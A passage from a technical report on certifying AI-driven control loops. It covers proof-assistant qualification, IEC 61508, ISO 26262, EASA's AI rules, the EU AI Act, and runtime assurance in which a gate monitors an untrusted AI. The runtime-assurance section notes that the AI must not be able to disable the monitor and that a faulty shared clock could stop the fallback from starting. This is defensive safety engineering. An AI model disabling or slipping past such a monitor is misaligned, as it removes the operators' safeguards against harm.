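If a tool replaces or automates a check and nobody verifies its output, the developer has to show that the tool can be trusted. DO-330 sets out how to do this and defines five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. A tool that generates flight code at software level A needs TQL-1, because its errors can end up in the aircraft. A proof assistant can miss an error but not introduce one, so it would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the team also used the proof to justify dropping some other activity at level A or B.

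For TQL-5, the team would write down what it needs the proof assistant to do and test this in its own environment. For a kernel, those tests should include invalid proofs that it must reject. TQL-4 also requires documented requirements for the tool itself, with evidence that it meets them. There seems to be no public example yet of Lean, Rocq or Isabelle/HOL going through this process.

Most of a proof assistant would not need qualification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that a tool should be qualified if its unverified output matters for safety. By this reasoning, a language model that writes Lean proofs needs no qualification because the kernel checks each proof. The kernel itself would need qualification, as would any SMT solver whose answers the team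 accepts without a proof.

A second kernel could in principle verify the first. But two kernels can both be wrong about the same proof, as the Collatz "disproof" showed, so an authority might still ask for one of them to be qualified.

Qualification applies to one version of a tool, and Lean has a new release every month. A ten-year project would have to keep using the version it qualified, including its bugs, or repeat part of the qualification when it upgrades. Keeping a small, stable checker for exported proofs qualified would be easier than keeping all of Lean qualified.

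### Factories and cars

Aviation standards specify which objectives a proof can meet. Standards in other industries mostly list techniques and recommend them more strongly as the risk rises.

| Standard | Field | Levels, from lowest to highest | Advice on formal proof or verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | aircraft | E to A | may replace specific reviews and tests |
| IEC 61508 | industrial equipment | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | recommends proof at SIL 2 and 3, highly recommends it at SIL 4 |
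| ISO 26262 | road vehicles | ASIL A to ASIL D | recommends formal verification of software units at ASIL C and D |

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 do not require a proof, because the developer can choose another technique and explain why it is adequate. A proof is also not sufficient on its own. Both standards require confidence in the tools used. A proof assistant would fall in the middle class of IEC 61508, for tools that can miss a fault but not introduce one. ISO 26262 also classifies tools by how likely other checks are to catch their errors.

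The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for a reasoned argument from the developer that the AI component is safe, including evidence about its training data. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a counterpart for functional safety in general, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body.

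### Aviation rules for learned components

A neural network has no line of code that corresponds to a requirement, so DO-178C's method of tracing between requirements and code does not work for it. EASA has been developing a replacement since before 2023. In its roadmap that year, the agency reported that it was already applying its guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are rules written for one product with novel features.

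EASA sorts AI by how people are involved. At level 1 the AI assists a person. At level 2 it can act automatically under human oversight, and at level 3 it acts with little or no human intervention in real time. An aviation version of the backlog loop would be level 3, since its AI corrects the backlog at every step and calls a person only when something fails.

EASA's first proposed rules for AI would not cover a control loop that an AI agent runs on its own. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the proposal is for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA published it in November 2025 as NPA 2025-07, a general framework for trustworthy AI that responds to the EU AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to them. A second proposal is meant to adapt the framework to individual fields of aviation. Unmanned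 Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that it was due in 2026.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper, non-binding guidance that adds level 3, along with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI. Comments closed on 12 August.

The industry's own standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write guidance on machine learning. SAE calls this guidance ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed the guidance as a draft due on 31 December, and listed an analysis of its gaps on reinforcement learning as due in June 2027.

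### Robustness under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly by use. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July, partly because the standards were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as safety components in water or electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. For aircraft and machinery, EU lawmakers chose to build the requirements into those sectors' own rules.

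The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and to resist attempts to exploit its vulnerabilities. Developers may achieve this robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and the backlog's fallback fits that description well. The article also mentions feedback loops, but in the narrower sense of a system that keeps learning and may take in its own biased outputs.

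Article 15 does not mention stability or proof. An input-to-state stability theorem would be good evidence of resilience, but the article gives no threshold that an assessor could compare with the backlog's limit of 10.

Standards are supposed to supply such details. If the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that each listed standard will have an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements, and robustness is one of the areas the Commission asked the standards to cover. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, decided that delayed standards could skip the final vote after a positive public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version.

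By July 2026 the quality management standard, EN 18286, had been published, while the standards on risk management, datasets and human oversight were still in development. CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, entered enquiry in May, with publication planned for January 2027.

Even official lists leave the status of the robustness standard unclear. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, gives the title of prEN 18229-2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes transparency. The Luxembourg list gives the standard's title as "Transparency".

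One published series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers formal methods for neural networks. It concerns the robustness of the network alone, so it corresponds to the first half of the two-part proof about a network and its plant.

### Certifying the gate instead of the AI

Nobody can yet certify a large model by tracing its behaviour to requirements, but a developer can try to make safety depend less on that behaviour by using runtime assurance. ASTM International, another standards organisation, describes this approach for aircraft in F3269. An untrusted function controls the system in normal use, a monitor checks for danger, and a switch hands control to a simple recovery function when necessary. The monitor, switch and recovery function need assurance that matches the hazard, while the untrusted function can have less.

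In the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, the pilot is the untrusted controller. The pilot flies freely until the predicted path is about to meet the ground, and then the system takes over and pulls up.

In the backlog example, the AI is the untrusted function, the gate checks its proposals, and −0.5·x is the recovery action. The recovery action also satisfies the gate's rule, so `backlog_bound` holds for any number of switches between the AI and the recovery action.

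The theorem does not cover the other fallback, −0.1·x, which takes over when readings are late. Its factor is outside the permitted range, and its readings are old. The team therefore needs a separate argument. Suppose the readings are up to two steps late and disturbances are at most 5, the safer limit from the test plan. The old reading differs from the current deviation by at most two changes. Each change is at most 0.1·M + 5, where M is the largest recent deviation. This gives

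|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.9·|x(k)| + 0.1·2·(0.1·M + 5) + 5 = 0.9·|x(k)| + 0.02·M + 6.

In the long run, |x(k)| and M have the same upper limit L, so L ≤ 0.92·L + 6, which gives L ≤ 75. The argument also works if the delay varies between zero and two steps. It gives no limit when readings are ten steps late, although the loop still settles if that delay is constant and nothing disturbs it.

An authority would ask more about the switch to the fallback. The monitor has to react while recovery is still possible, and the AI must not be able to disable it. If the gate and the timestamp check rely on the same faulty clock, late readings can look current, so the fallback never starts.

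Runtime assurance may affect whether the AI Act's strictest rules apply. Under the amended Act, a safety component prevents or reduces risks, or endangers people or property if it fails. The gate has a safety function but contains no AI. A developer could argue that the AI is not a safety component because the gate makes its failures harmless. Relying on this argument without asking the authority would be unwise, because the definition does not specify whether to judge the AI with or without its gate.

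### Language model agents

No scheme described here has technical criteria for the stability of a language model agent's loop. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA left generative AI out of its first proposed rules and plans to deal with it later. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) reports that the draft concept paper includes language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be. EUROCAE's working group lists no document about language models.

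The AI Act can apply to an agent because of its use, regardless of the technology it contains. The July amendment also created a code, AIH 0401, for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". Notified bodies, the organisations that assess high-risk systems for compliance, can use the code to apply for authority to assess agents, but it doesn't specify what they should check. Many systems will never go to a notified body, because among the listed uses only biometric systems currently involve one. Developers of the other listed systems assess themselves.

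There seems to be no publicly known case of a language model agent's control loop being certified based on a machine-checked stability proof. This is unsurprising, since most of the relevant rules are drafts or not yet in force. A company may advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, not whether a particular loop is stable.

### An assurance case for the backlog

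An assurance case is a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to its evidence and assumptions. Developers can write one without waiting for the missing standards. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, how it relates to the safety assessment, and how the operator will notice problems after deployment.

Suppose the tasks are urgent repairs in a city's water network, and each correction moves jobs to or from outside contractors. Replacing the AI model requires measuring the disturbances again and may also have legal consequences. A high-risk system already in use before December 2027 generally comes under the new rules only if its design changes significantly, and the amended article does not define a significant change. The team should therefore ask the authority before replacing the model.

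| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Who checks it | What triggers re-approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long-run deviation of 17 repairs, or 75 with late readings, endangers nobody | hazard analysis | urgent leaks still come first | water company and safety assessor | new kinds of repair, fewer crews |
| The gate's rule keeps the long-run deviation below 17 | Lean theorem, rebuilt and rechecked | disturbances are at most 5 per step | proof reviewer; operations staff for the 5 | new rule or step length, repeated disturbances above 5 |
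| The running gate obeys the rule | proof about the compiled program, tests on the production computer | the AI has no other way to change the backlog | software assessor and security testers | new code, compiler, computer or account permissions |
| Late readings trigger the fallback | delay measurements at the busiest times, deliberate faults | the clocks are correct | test engineers | new sensor, database or network |
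| The fallback keeps the long-run deviation within 75 | the calculation above, once Lean has checked it | readings are at most two steps late | proof reviewer and test engineers | new fallback, longer delays |
| Changing the AI does not weaken these limits | theorem for every permitted correction, disturbances measured with the current model | the AI does not push disturbances above 5 | operations staff | new model version, instructions or tools |
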